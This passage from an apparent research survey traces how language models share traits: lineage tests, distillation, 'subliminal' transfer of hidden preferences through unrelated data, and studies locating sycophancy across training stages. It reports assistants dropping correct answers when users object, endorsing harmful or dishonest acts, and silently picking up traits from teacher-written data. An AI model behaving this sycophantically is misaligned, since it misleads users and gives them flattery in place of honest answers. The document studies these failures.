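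Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models each. When given the actual training examples, TRACE-Edge identified the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing in a seven-model tree. With fresh examples from the same datasets, its accuracy fell to 56%. The method also requires the probabilities behind a model's answers, a list of every task developers might have used for fine-tuning, and, for these results, the identity of the original base model. People comparing commercial assistants usually lack this information, though an auditor may have it.

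Even one-word answers can help identify a model's family. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, gave 165 models prompts such as "name a random number between 1 and 100". Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own favourites. Using ten such tasks in four languages, Bruckner assigned each model to the family of the model with the most similar answers. This was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. It is a weak test, but the whole survey cost less than $35.

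In the survey, Bruckner also couldn't distinguish the answers of a flagship model sold under a company's own brand from those of an open model in Alibaba's Qwen family. In 10 of 34 comparisons of the same named model from two hosting services, the pair differed by more than the range he found for different models. Brand names are therefore a poor unit for counting cases, since one model may be sold under two brands and two models may share a name.

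Access to the weights allows a much stronger test. A modern language model passes information through a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to what it receives. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, multiply the weight matrices within a block together and remove the component that trained models generally share. What remains is specific to the model and its relatives. On small language models of about 30 million parameters (adjustable weights), the method separated all 21 related pairs from all 24 unrelated pairs, even when they had trained the descendant further, compressed it or deleted some of its weights. It also picked out the three documented descendants of Meta's LLaMA-2 from a group that included seven independently trained models with a compatible design.

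The 24 unrelated pairs included distilled models. *Distillation* means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. A student that starts from fresh weights may behave very much like its teacher, but Thakur and Khoury's test correctly treats the two as unrelated. Methods based on outputs have trouble distinguishing this kind of borrowing from common descent. Their test requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same width, and a match shows shared ancestry but not which model came first.

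A model can also have several ancestors if it was fine-tuned in successive rounds or made by merging the weights of two models. To find them, Qiu and colleagues test whether the closest model in a pool of candidates is significantly closer to the target than the candidates are on average. If it is, they move it from the pool to the list of ancestors and repeat the test until no candidate passes. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list included both 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average.

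### What models borrow from one another

A family tree that correctly traced which models inherited weights from which would still miss what models on different branches share for other reasons. The most general reason is that they were trained on some of the same web text. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured the resulting similarity in *TokenPrint*. They gave 32 models 250 prompts, mostly about facts, and recorded each model's 20 most likely next tokens. They defined the overlap between two models as the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists that share 10 tokens have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. To correct for tokens that are common everywhere, they subtracted the overlap between lists from different prompts.

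| Relationship | Pairs | Overlap | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, and the base model it started from | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Larger and smaller models from one family | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No known connection | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

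The models with the same training data all belong to the Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. They also share a tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) and a training recipe, so the data may not explain all of the overlap. Wu and colleagues therefore compared Pythia with other models trained on the Pile. RWKV, which has a different architecture, overlapped with Pythia as much as the Pythia models did with one another, at 0.43 after correction, on a slightly different measure. Models from the chip company Cerebras, which have their own tokenizer and recipe, reached 0.35. Pairs with no documented relationship scored 0.15.

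This is good evidence that a shared corpus makes separately built models alike. It doesn't show that a corpus matters more than weights, though the top two rows of the table might suggest it. The second row covers only three pairs, and in each pair extensive further training had changed the model. An ordinary pair, Qwen2.5-32B and its assistant version, had an overlap of 0.81. Overlap also measures how similarly two models continue factual prompts, not the correlation between their rates of flattery, which is needed to calculate the effective number of cases.

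Two companies that buy ratings from the same annotation supplier may also get them from the same raters, working under similar instructions. If so, any preference those raters have for agreeable answers will enter both reward models. Outsiders can rarely check whether companies share raters, because companies seldom publish their contracts or rater instructions.

Model-written data is easier to trace when the training recipe is public. OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained from the institute's own base model, but models from Alibaba and OpenAI helped shape its behaviour. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the answers in 125,000 of the comparisons used for its preference optimization. In another 125,000, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 open models. Open recipes often use model-written example answers for supervised fine-tuning too.

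With distillation, a model can get its weights from one developer and much of its behaviour from another. DeepSeek made several small reasoning models by training Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its own R1. Wu and colleagues found that the 14-billion-parameter version's closest match was another R1 student, trained from a different Qwen model, rather than its own base model. In that one case, sharing a teacher model seems to have made models more alike than sharing weights did.

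When an assistant gives a rival product's name as its own, that is a sign that its training data included the rival's output, since developers have little reason to reward the mistake. But the wrong name doesn't show how the output got there. The developer may have deliberately trained the model on the rival's answers, bought data without knowing that a model wrote it, or collected web pages where users had posted their conversations with the rival. A correct name is only weak evidence that nothing was borrowed, because a developer can delete the rival's name from the data, or teach the model its own name, without removing anything else that came from the rival.

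### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing a rival's name may leave other traits in place, even when nothing in the text appears to express them. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how the experimenters tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, for example, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any data that explicitly mentions the trait and fine-tune a student model on the remaining numbers. The student sometimes answers "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and Cloud and colleagues also found it in a Qwen model.

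In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, the transfer depended on the student and the teacher sharing a starting point, and they offered a mathematical account of why. Suppose a small change in the teacher's weights produces its liking for cats. The same change slightly alters the numbers it generates. When a student with the same starting weights is trained to reproduce those numbers, its own weights will, under suitable conditions, shift partly in the direction of the teacher's change. The student therefore acquires some of the liking for cats. If the student starts with different weights, the changes that help it reproduce the numbers may have nothing to do with cats. Consistent with this account, the researchers found no transfer between models that started from separate random weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a later finding that most of the effect depends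 on a few positions in the data, where teachers with different traits would have produced different tokens.

More recent work has weakened the condition about the starting point. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students from small base models, along with control students that learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers. They counted how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any of the controls did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a typical gain among those runs of 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, it happened in 19% of runs, still far more often than expected by chance, but the typical gain was only 0.8 points. The trait even passed weakly between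 Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures.

Number frequencies explain part of this. Tang and colleagues recorded how often a biased teacher began with each number, then generated new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In Pythia, these sequences preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer within the same model, but in OLMo only 5% to 36%. In earlier experiments on larger assistants, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so what carries the effect seems to vary from model to model.

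A shared starting point mattered less when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of only on its text. In experiments with larger models, this training passed the preference between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Among the small Pythia models, sharing a starting point gave no consistent advantage. Companies often train this way when they distil their own models, but it is harder for someone copying a rival's model, since many commercial services return only text.

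*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed that subliminal learning occurs, but its strength varied with the trait and the task, and some models didn't show it at all. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. That can't be the whole explanation, since Tang and colleagues also got the effect when they trained all the weights.

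Scores, as well as text, can carry a trait from one model to another. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student learned only from its own answers and the scores a judge model gave them, but it could still pick up the judge's trait. The experiments detected no transfer when a judge with the same preference came from a different model or different data. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed traits down chains in which each student taught the next. If a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly after that.

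These results make hidden transfer a more serious possibility within one company's models than between companies with separate base models. But most of the experiments concern harmless preferences for animals, and number sequences are an unusually poor medium. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between different model families through ordinary prose, which is what companies usually borrow, after the experimenters had filtered it.

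### Sycophancy from neutral-looking data

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, that sycophantic agreement, one of the failures that recur across companies, transferred through neutral data in a real training process. They studied the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. They tested it with 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After each answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake. The score is the share of correct answers that the model then changed to wrong ones.

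OLMo 3 gave in to users 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after preference optimization with DPO. Most of the rise came from comparisons in which Qwen3-32B, a fairly large model, had written every preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B, a very small one, had written every rejected answer. The developers chose this pair because the larger model generally writes better answers, but it also gave in to users 22.5 times as often.

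The training data contained almost nothing that resembled the test. Only 4% of the examples were conversations with more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in only 11 examples, and the model didn't wrongly give way in any of them. Blank and colleagues also found that the preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%), which counts against a more general preference for agreement as another possible source. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time.

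The explanation they propose follows from how DPO works. DPO implicitly scores an answer *y* by how much more probable it has become under the model in training than it was at the start. If one teacher *C* writes all the preferred answers and another teacher *R* writes all the rejected ones, the score that best explains the choices is

ln(*p*C(*y*)/*p*R(*y*)),

which is high for answers that *C* is much more likely than *R* to write. Training therefore pushes the student towards whatever distinguishes *C* from *R*. That includes better answers, and apparently also a readiness to give in that no single example displays.

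Blank and colleagues tested this by exchanging the labels on the same texts, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones. The student gave in 35% of the time when trained on this part of the data with the original labels, and 0.6% of the time with the labels reversed. They also trained 15 students with different pairs of teachers from the Qwen, OLMo 2 and Llama families. The log of the ratio of the two teachers' rates of giving in accounted for about three-quarters of the variation among the students (*R*² = 0.76). Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did, which fits the idea that the student learns from the difference between the teachers.

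The signal behind the failure seems to be spread thinly over the data, so a company that searched its data for flattering answers would probably find nothing to delete. Removing the 60,000 examples that a detection method ranked as most responsible did not reduce the failure, and about 75,000 randomly chosen examples were enough to produce it in full.

The result also held for Tülu 3, an assistant built on Llama. Its original preference data came from a mixture of models, and its rate of giving in fell slightly during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in that data with new ones from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled. All their student models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they tested only one kind of sycophancy, so the same mechanism may not explain the behavior of much larger commercial assistants.

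This is borrowing, because the trait came from another developer's models, through the data those models wrote and the labels attached to it. It also involves selection on a tied trait, like the salamanders' webbed feet, because the developers wanted the larger model's quality and got its compliance too. If two companies both used these Qwen models as teachers, their assistants would get the failure from the same source. If each company used its own large and small models, the same rule of preferring the larger model could make both assistants more compliant without anything passing between them, which would be common selection. The finished assistants might look the same in either case.

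### Is a shared corpus an ancestor or an environment?

This problem is harder when models share training text. Two companies might train base models from scratch on largely the same web pages, and both models might show the same failure. If the corpus is like a common ancestor, both models inherited a failure that arose once. If it is like a common environment, each model acquired the failure separately under the same conditions, as the *Anolis* lizards acquired their body types on different islands.

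One argument for a common ancestor is that a corpus records particular sentences, errors and habits, which a base model learns to reproduce. If ten models repeat a wrong date for a battle that appears on thousands of web pages, they have not made the mistake independently. This is Galton's problem again. The Pile models also support this view. After less than 1% of their training, two Pythia models already had a corrected overlap of 0.25, but the right answer was among their 20 most likely tokens for only 2% of the factual prompts, so they had not become alike by converging on the truth.

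The training corpus is much more like a habitat than a parent. Each model starts from its own random weights and has no traits to inherit. Training then adjusts the weights step by step to predict the text better, and the corpus determines which adjustments help. RWKV and Pythia arrived at similar predictions with different architectures, just as unrelated animals can arrive at similar shapes in the same surroundings. On this view, the early overlap is expected, because any system fitted to the same text will pick up its most common patterns first. Biologists also don't discount the four islands for having the same climate and the same kinds of twig, because that similarity makes the islands useful as repeated trials.

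Both sides can account for the overlap, so measuring it more precisely won't settle the disagreement. As with the sticklebacks, they disagree partly about which events to count. Ten models trained on one corpus are ten trials of what that corpus does to a model, but only one trial of whether training on human text in general produces the failure. So even on the environmental view, a survey of similar models is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests.

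A working test is whether the corpus contains examples of the behaviour or only creates conditions that favour it. If a corpus includes forum threads in which people abandon a correct answer as soon as someone objects, models that do the same may all be copying those threads. The corpus then acts like an ancestor, and the case belongs under borrowing. Another corpus might mention many obscure people once each and rarely include anyone admitting ignorance. A model trained on it may invent birthdays for obscure people even if every birthday in the corpus is correct. Here the corpus acts like an environment, and the explanation is constraint, or common selection if later training also rewards confident guesses.

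Researchers could apply the test by searching the corpus for examples of the behaviour, removing them and training again. If the failure disappears, the models were probably copying it. If it persists, they could try a different corpus with similar general statistics, which would serve as an outgroup.

Subliminal learning and the OLMo 3 result show where this test can go wrong. A list of numbers doesn't display a love of cats, and the Qwen answers didn't show a model giving in to pressure, so a search of either dataset would find nothing and wrongly suggest an environment. Testing model-written data therefore also requires having a model without the trait write the same kind of text. If the trait disappears from the student, it came from the original author, however neutral the text looks. Blank and colleagues did something close to this when they changed the teachers and kept the prompts.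 Web text is harder to test because it has millions of authors, some of them now language models, and the companies with the most widely used assistants don't publish their training corpora.

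## Sycophancy: at which stage of training it appears

Chat assistants from many companies side with their users more readily than people do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that on average they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models, listed in the paper's 2025 preprint, came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

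The clearest comparison with people comes from 3,027 requests for advice that a Reddit user or professional columnist had answered. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the tested models, judged whether each answer affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. Cheng and colleagues excluded answers that took no explicit position. Of the rest, 39% of the human answers affirmed the user, and the models' share was 48% higher on average. This seems to mean percentage points, because the chart labels each model with its difference from the human figure. If so, the average model affirmed the user in about 87% of these answers. Excluding neutral answers left a typical model with only 885 advice answers, but the models still endorsed users' actions much more than people did when the researchers counted the neutral answers in other ways.

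Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The forum had ruled against every poster, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because every mistake on these posts favours the user, and a model that answered at random would side with the poster about half the time. On a third set, 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models affirmed the user 47% of the time.

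The 11 models count as far fewer than 11 independent cases, since Meta made three of them and OpenAI and Mistral made two each. If they were correlated as in the earlier invented example (0.8 within a developer and 0.3 between developers), they would provide about as much information as 2.5 independent models. All 11 are finished assistants, so the survey can't show at which stage of training the behaviour appeared.

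### One name for several behaviours

Cheng and colleagues measured approval of what users do. Other researchers use "sycophancy" for different behaviours, such as dropping a correct answer when the user objects. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by what the model favours and how openly it does so. A model can favour the user's position (a claim or an opinion) or the user as a person (their abilities or feelings), either openly or through tone, framing and omission. Forty-four of the papers covered open agreement with a user's factual or logical error, while only one covered indirect deference to a user's abilities, such as judging their work by a lower standard.

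Testing a different sycophantic behaviour can reverse how models rank. SycEval, a benchmark that disputes a model's factual answers, ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested. ELEPHANT, a benchmark of personal advice built by Cheng and colleagues, ranked it as the least sycophantic. Training a model to stand by its factual answers may not change how it responds to someone describing a family quarrel.

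Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours. Almost all (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they often disagreed about what counts as sycophancy. A single researcher's rating had a reliability of 0.18, where 1 is perfect. The average of all 106 had a reliability of 0.96, so the group's ranking is stable despite these disagreements. The behaviour they rated highest was changing a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user pushes back.

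Ye and colleagues cite an experiment by Daniel Vennemeyer and others, who found that models have separate internal representations of agreeing with users and praising them, and that researchers can strengthen or weaken one behaviour without the other. A survey that finds "sycophancy" everywhere may therefore be combining traits with different origins, so it makes sense to look for each one's origin separately.

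### The dispute over base models

Early studies disagreed about whether base models are sycophantic. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues described a user's background and opinions to a model, then asked a question on which that user would clearly take one side. Large base models already tended to take the user's side, and RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's PaLM base models with 62 billion or more parameters. It increased with model size, and instruction training increased it further. The same year, the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of Perez's tests, about opinions on language research, on OpenAI's models. The base models showed little or no sycophancy, while later instruction-trained models clearly agreed with the user.

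Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, think researchers have disagreed partly because they measured two different behaviours. Perez and Wei put the user's opinion in the prompt, before the model had answered. Others let the model answer and then objected to its answer, and some of them concluded that post-training causes sycophancy. This is a reasonable account of much of the literature, but it can't explain nostalgebraist's result, which came from one of Perez's tests. Differences between the base models may explain that result instead.

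### How far a claim moves a model

Yao and colleagues tested both behaviours on 13 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. The main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues count five lineages: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. But Tülu 3 and Meta's own Llama assistant both start from the Llama 3.1 base model, so the five lineages have four independent starting points.

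Each model answered multiple-choice questions from four datasets, first on their own and then after a sentence naming one of the options, such as "I think the answer is B." The researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each letter. For a model that prefers option *a* when the user suggests option *x*, they defined three measures:

- The *gap* is ln *p*(*a*) − ln *p*(*x*), the model's lead for its own answer over the suggested one.
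- The *push* is the gap without the suggestion minus the gap with it, so it measures how much of the lead the suggestion removed.
- A *flip* occurs when *x* becomes the model's top answer. This requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose two models correctly choose C, and the user suggests B. A base model gives C a probability of 0.50 and B 0.25, so the gap between their log-probabilities is ln 2, or 0.69. A post-trained model gives C 0.97 and B 0.01, so its gap is ln 97, or 4.57. If the suggestion reduces the gap by 2 in both models, the base model's gap falls to −1.31. B is now 3.7 times as likely as C, and the answer flips. The post-trained model's gap falls to 2.57, and C is still 13 times as likely as B. A researcher who counted only flips would conclude that post-training had made the model less sycophantic, although the suggestion influenced both models equally.

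The real models behaved much like this. Post-training increased the models' leads by a factor of roughly 2 to 20 but changed their accuracy by only a few points on three of the four datasets. When the suggestion came before the answer, the post-trained models flipped less often than their base models, but the suggestion didn't push them any less.

Yao and colleagues then varied who made the claim and how forcefully. They ranked the sentences by how strongly each one influenced a given model and picked out ten comparisons, such as whether a professor's statement has more influence than one from a stranger who is almost always wrong. For each comparison, they checked whether the base model and its released descendant gave the same order. Across five lineages and four datasets, the order matched in 196 of 200 checks.

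These checks are far from independent, since they repeat ten comparisons and 80 of them use the same Llama base model. They also partly reflect the effect of mentioning an option, rather than deference. Adding the neutral sentence "One of the listed options is B" made B more likely, with between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. In the base models, the unreliable stranger had about the same effect as this bare mention. The base models distinguished between sources only weakly, since the professor's statement or the user's own opinion made the odds of the suggested answer about 2.7 times what they were with the bare mention.

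Post-training magnified the differences in some lineages but not in others. In the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, suggestions from the professor and the user had an effect two to four units larger than a bare mention. In the models built on Llama 3.1, the differences were roughly the same as in the base model. Only the post-trained models gave less weight to the unreliable stranger, and most of the small ones did so only slightly. In further tests on Llama and Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters, suggestions influenced large models about as much as small ones.

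### Giving up an answer when the user objects

Yao and colleagues got a different result when the user objected after the model had answered. Their plainest objection was "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and names no alternative. They divided each model's correct answers into five equal groups, from the least to the most firmly held. The Llama and Mistral base models changed at most 20% of the answers in any group, while Qwen's changed more than 20% in its two least firm groups. All three changed almost none of their firmest answers. OLMo 2's base model stopped replying with a letter, so the researchers couldn't score it.

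Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned its answers more often than its base model did at every level of certainty. The released assistants abandoned more than half of their least firm answers, and Llama's assistant abandoned nearly all of them. Even for the firmest answers, the assistants' rates ranged from 6% to 52%.

The three measurable base models provide four separate trials of post-training because two assistants were built on Llama 3.1, much as sticklebacks from one sea colonised separate lakes. If post-training were equally likely to make a model more or less yielding, all four assistants would become more yielding 1 time in 16, so the size of the change is better evidence than the number of assistants that became more yielding.

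Sycophancy was already present after SFT. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint gave in to users most often, and DPO reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at each stage, through SFT, DPO and the final round of training.

Naming an alternative had a much stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", post-trained models switched to B on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence placed before the question changed only 12% to 52% of their answers. All the OLMo 2 assistants changed even their firmest answers every time, while Qwen's assistant changed only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

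The base models were less steadfast here too. Llama's base model switched answers about half the time, no matter how certain it had been. The base models' resistance to a bare objection may also have little to do with confidence. Developers haven't trained a base model to treat an objection as a request to reconsider, and it may repeat its earlier letter because text is often repetitive. All these results concern single-letter answers and one round of objection, so they may not hold for models that reason at length before answering.

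### Three training pipelines, stage by stage

In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of experts agreed that RLHF or other preference learning, which comes after SFT, is the primary cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested that view on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have released checkpoints from every major training stage.

They used three benchmarks. For SycEval, they asked maths and medical questions and disputed the answers with rebuttals that escalated from a simple objection to appeals to authority, reasons and citations. The score is how often models changed correct answers to incorrect ones. Perez's opinion test measures how often the model takes the user's side, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures how far the model protects the user's self-image when giving advice, for instance by validating their feelings or accepting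 their account without question. On all three, higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimization | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
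| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained checkpoint. Preference optimization raised the score in four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four, and left it unchanged in one.

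The 92% figure understates how much preference optimization sometimes mattered. Tülu 3's score on the opinion test rose from 84.8% to 92.0%, so the share of answers not siding with the user fell almost by half, from 15.2% to 8.0%. Measured from the neutral point of 50%, the SFT checkpoint had 83% of the later checkpoint's bias. OLMo 3 also became more sycophantic on all three benchmarks during preference optimization, which matches the direction of Blank and colleagues' finding about its preference data. Its largest late rise came in a final stage of reinforcement learning, which raised its opinion score from 81.8% to 93.5%.

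Even so, preference optimization clearly isn't responsible for most of the sycophancy in these models. On ELEPHANT, the measure closest to the behaviour in Cheng and colleagues' survey, scores rose by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the SFT checkpoint. Most of that rise came from validating the user and avoiding direct guidance. The base models already tended to accept the user's framing.

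SycEval shows the opposite pattern, with base models scoring highest. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Yao and colleagues, especially since both tests included the Llama 3.1 base model, from which Tülu 3 was trained. That model mostly kept its answers under a bare objection in Yao and colleagues' test but scored 59% on SycEval. The SycEval rebuttals offered arguments and citations, and the model replied in free text that another model then judged, so the two tests require different things of a model. Yao and colleagues also cite Rifo Genadi and others, who found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave in to a bare challenge about half the time. The claim that base models keep their answers when challenged therefore applies to some models and one kind of objection.

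Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They identified a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguishes agreeing with the user's opinion from disagreeing, and scored samples of the training data by how strongly they activated it. SFT and preference examples had broadly similar scores, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. In every family, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues present this as suggestive, which seems right, because DPO learns from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, and the number of examples is a poor guide to how much it changes a model. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones.

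Yang and colleagues' most important caveat is that frontier models, which had themselves been through preference training, generated a sizable portion of the SFT data. If that training made them sycophantic, SFT could have passed the trait on. Yang and colleagues can't check this because the frontier developers don't publish detailed recipes. Their results show that preference optimization adds fairly little sycophancy within these three pipelines, but they don't show whether the sycophancy would have arisen if nobody had ever used it.

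### A conflicting result about claims in the prompt

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, also compared base models with the assistants trained from them and concluded that post-training largely creates the susceptibility. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice prompts in five model families. The cues included a user's suggestion, an irrelevant argument, worked examples with wrong answers and a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. They did not test the "Are you sure?" objection, so their evidence concerns deference to what is already in the prompt.

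In four of the five families, the base model almost never followed the cues. Llama's base model flipped on 11 questions, compared with about 5,950 for its assistant. These counts also depend on how many questions each model answered correctly without the cue. But the difference is also large in the rates Gupta and colleagues give for OLMo 2, whose base model flipped on 5.3% of the questions it knew, compared with 57.7% after SFT.

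This conflicts with what Yao and colleagues found. The two groups tested four of the same model families, used some of the same datasets and defined a flip in nearly the same way. Yao and colleagues found that post-trained models flip less than their base models when a claim comes before the answer, while Gupta and colleagues found that most flip far more. Yao and colleagues suggest that measuring the push reconciles the two studies, but it can't do so fully, because the flip rates themselves disagree. The prompts could explain some of the disagreement. Gupta and colleagues adapted theirs from a benchmark designed for step-by-step reasoning, and several of their cues make no claim about the answer. But Llama's 11 flips also cover the prompts with an explicit suggestion from the user, so the mixture of cues can't be the whole explanation.

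Evidence from the models' internal activity narrows the disagreement somewhat. Gupta and colleagues took questions on which an assistant had either given in or resisted, and tested whether they could predict which it had done from the base model's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.70 when the prompt contained the user's suggestion and 0.54 without it. For the other cues, removing the cue made hardly any difference. The base models therefore seem to register a user's suggestion even in a test where they rarely act on it.

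The fifth family was Qwen2.5, whose base model flipped on 5,580 questions, more than its assistant did. Gupta and colleagues point out that Alibaba used earlier Qwen assistants to filter this model's training text and to write some of it. They couldn't test whether this caused the unusual result. Still, a base model trained partly on assistants' writing may already have traits from those assistants' post-training, which would complicate using base models as ancestors.

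### Which explanations fit each behaviour

Common descent can explain why Tülu 3 and Meta's Llama assistant respond alike to a claim in the prompt, but not why four separately trained base models rank sources similarly. Common selection by raters is also unlikely at that stage, because nobody had yet rewarded the models for pleasing users, so the remaining explanations are constraint and borrowing.

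Constraint fits better because a model trained to predict text should learn that an option mentioned just before a question is more likely to come up in the answer, and that a claim from a professor is more likely to be right than one from an unknown speaker. Almost any large collection of human writing could teach both lessons, so the model need not copy particular passages in which someone defers to an expert. Giving weight to a professor's claim is sensible, but it becomes a failure when it overrides an answer the model would otherwise get right. The four base models probably share much of their web text, so an outgroup trained on very different text would be a better test of constraint.

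Post-training then strengthened the deference in three of the four lineages, which resembles the parallel selection on inherited variation seen in sticklebacks. The Llama models show that this strengthening isn't inevitable. Gupta and colleagues' results make it uncertain how often the weak tendency in base models changes an answer, so this explanation depends partly on which test is used.

Giving up an answer when a user objects without giving a reason looks more like a product of post-training. Yao and colleagues found low rates in the base models they could measure, which is evidence against common descent from those models and against the idea that learning to predict text is enough to produce the failure. The best explanations are borrowing and common selection. The failure appears early, which favours borrowing, since other assistants wrote many of the SFT examples. One test would be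 to train the same base model on example answers written entirely by people. If the resulting assistant kept its answers when users objected, the model-written examples would be the likely source.

Even if models learned sycophancy from examples written by other assistants, those assistants must have acquired it somehow, plausibly because their own preference training applied the same selection pressure. In the open models, preference optimization made capitulation less common in Tülu 3 but more common in OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. If every developer's preference data rewarded giving in, the rate should have risen in all three. The effect seems to depend on what each developer's data rewards, but comparing successive stages can't separate the effect of the data from that of the training method, because both change at once.

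## Sycophancy: whether training on approval selects for it

A common explanation for sycophancy is that people like answers that agree with them, so training on their approval makes models more agreeable. This is a claim about selection, which requires that a model's possible answers to the same request vary in how much they agree with the user, that the more agreeable answers earn a higher reward, and that training makes those answers more frequent as a result. An assistant could also learn to flatter everyone without such selection, for instance by copying example answers during SFT.

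### What raters and reward models prefer

Later papers often cite *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) for this claim. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to like it, gave up correct answers when the user objected, moved towards the user's guesses and repeated the user's mistakes about who wrote a famous poem. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Sharma and colleagues took the consistency across assistants as a sign that the cause might lie in how companies train them. Biologists make the same kind of inference from convergence, but the consistency is weak evidence here because all five assistants had learned from human feedback.

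They therefore examined the feedback itself, using 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. A regression estimated how much each feature influenced the choice when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of the choice. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and the crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers.

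Users are often right, so a preference for agreement isn't necessarily a preference for sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers from the same Anthropic dataset and two others on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They also labelled each user's claim with categories such as valid, invalid and contested. The table gives the share of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

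| Dataset | Raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
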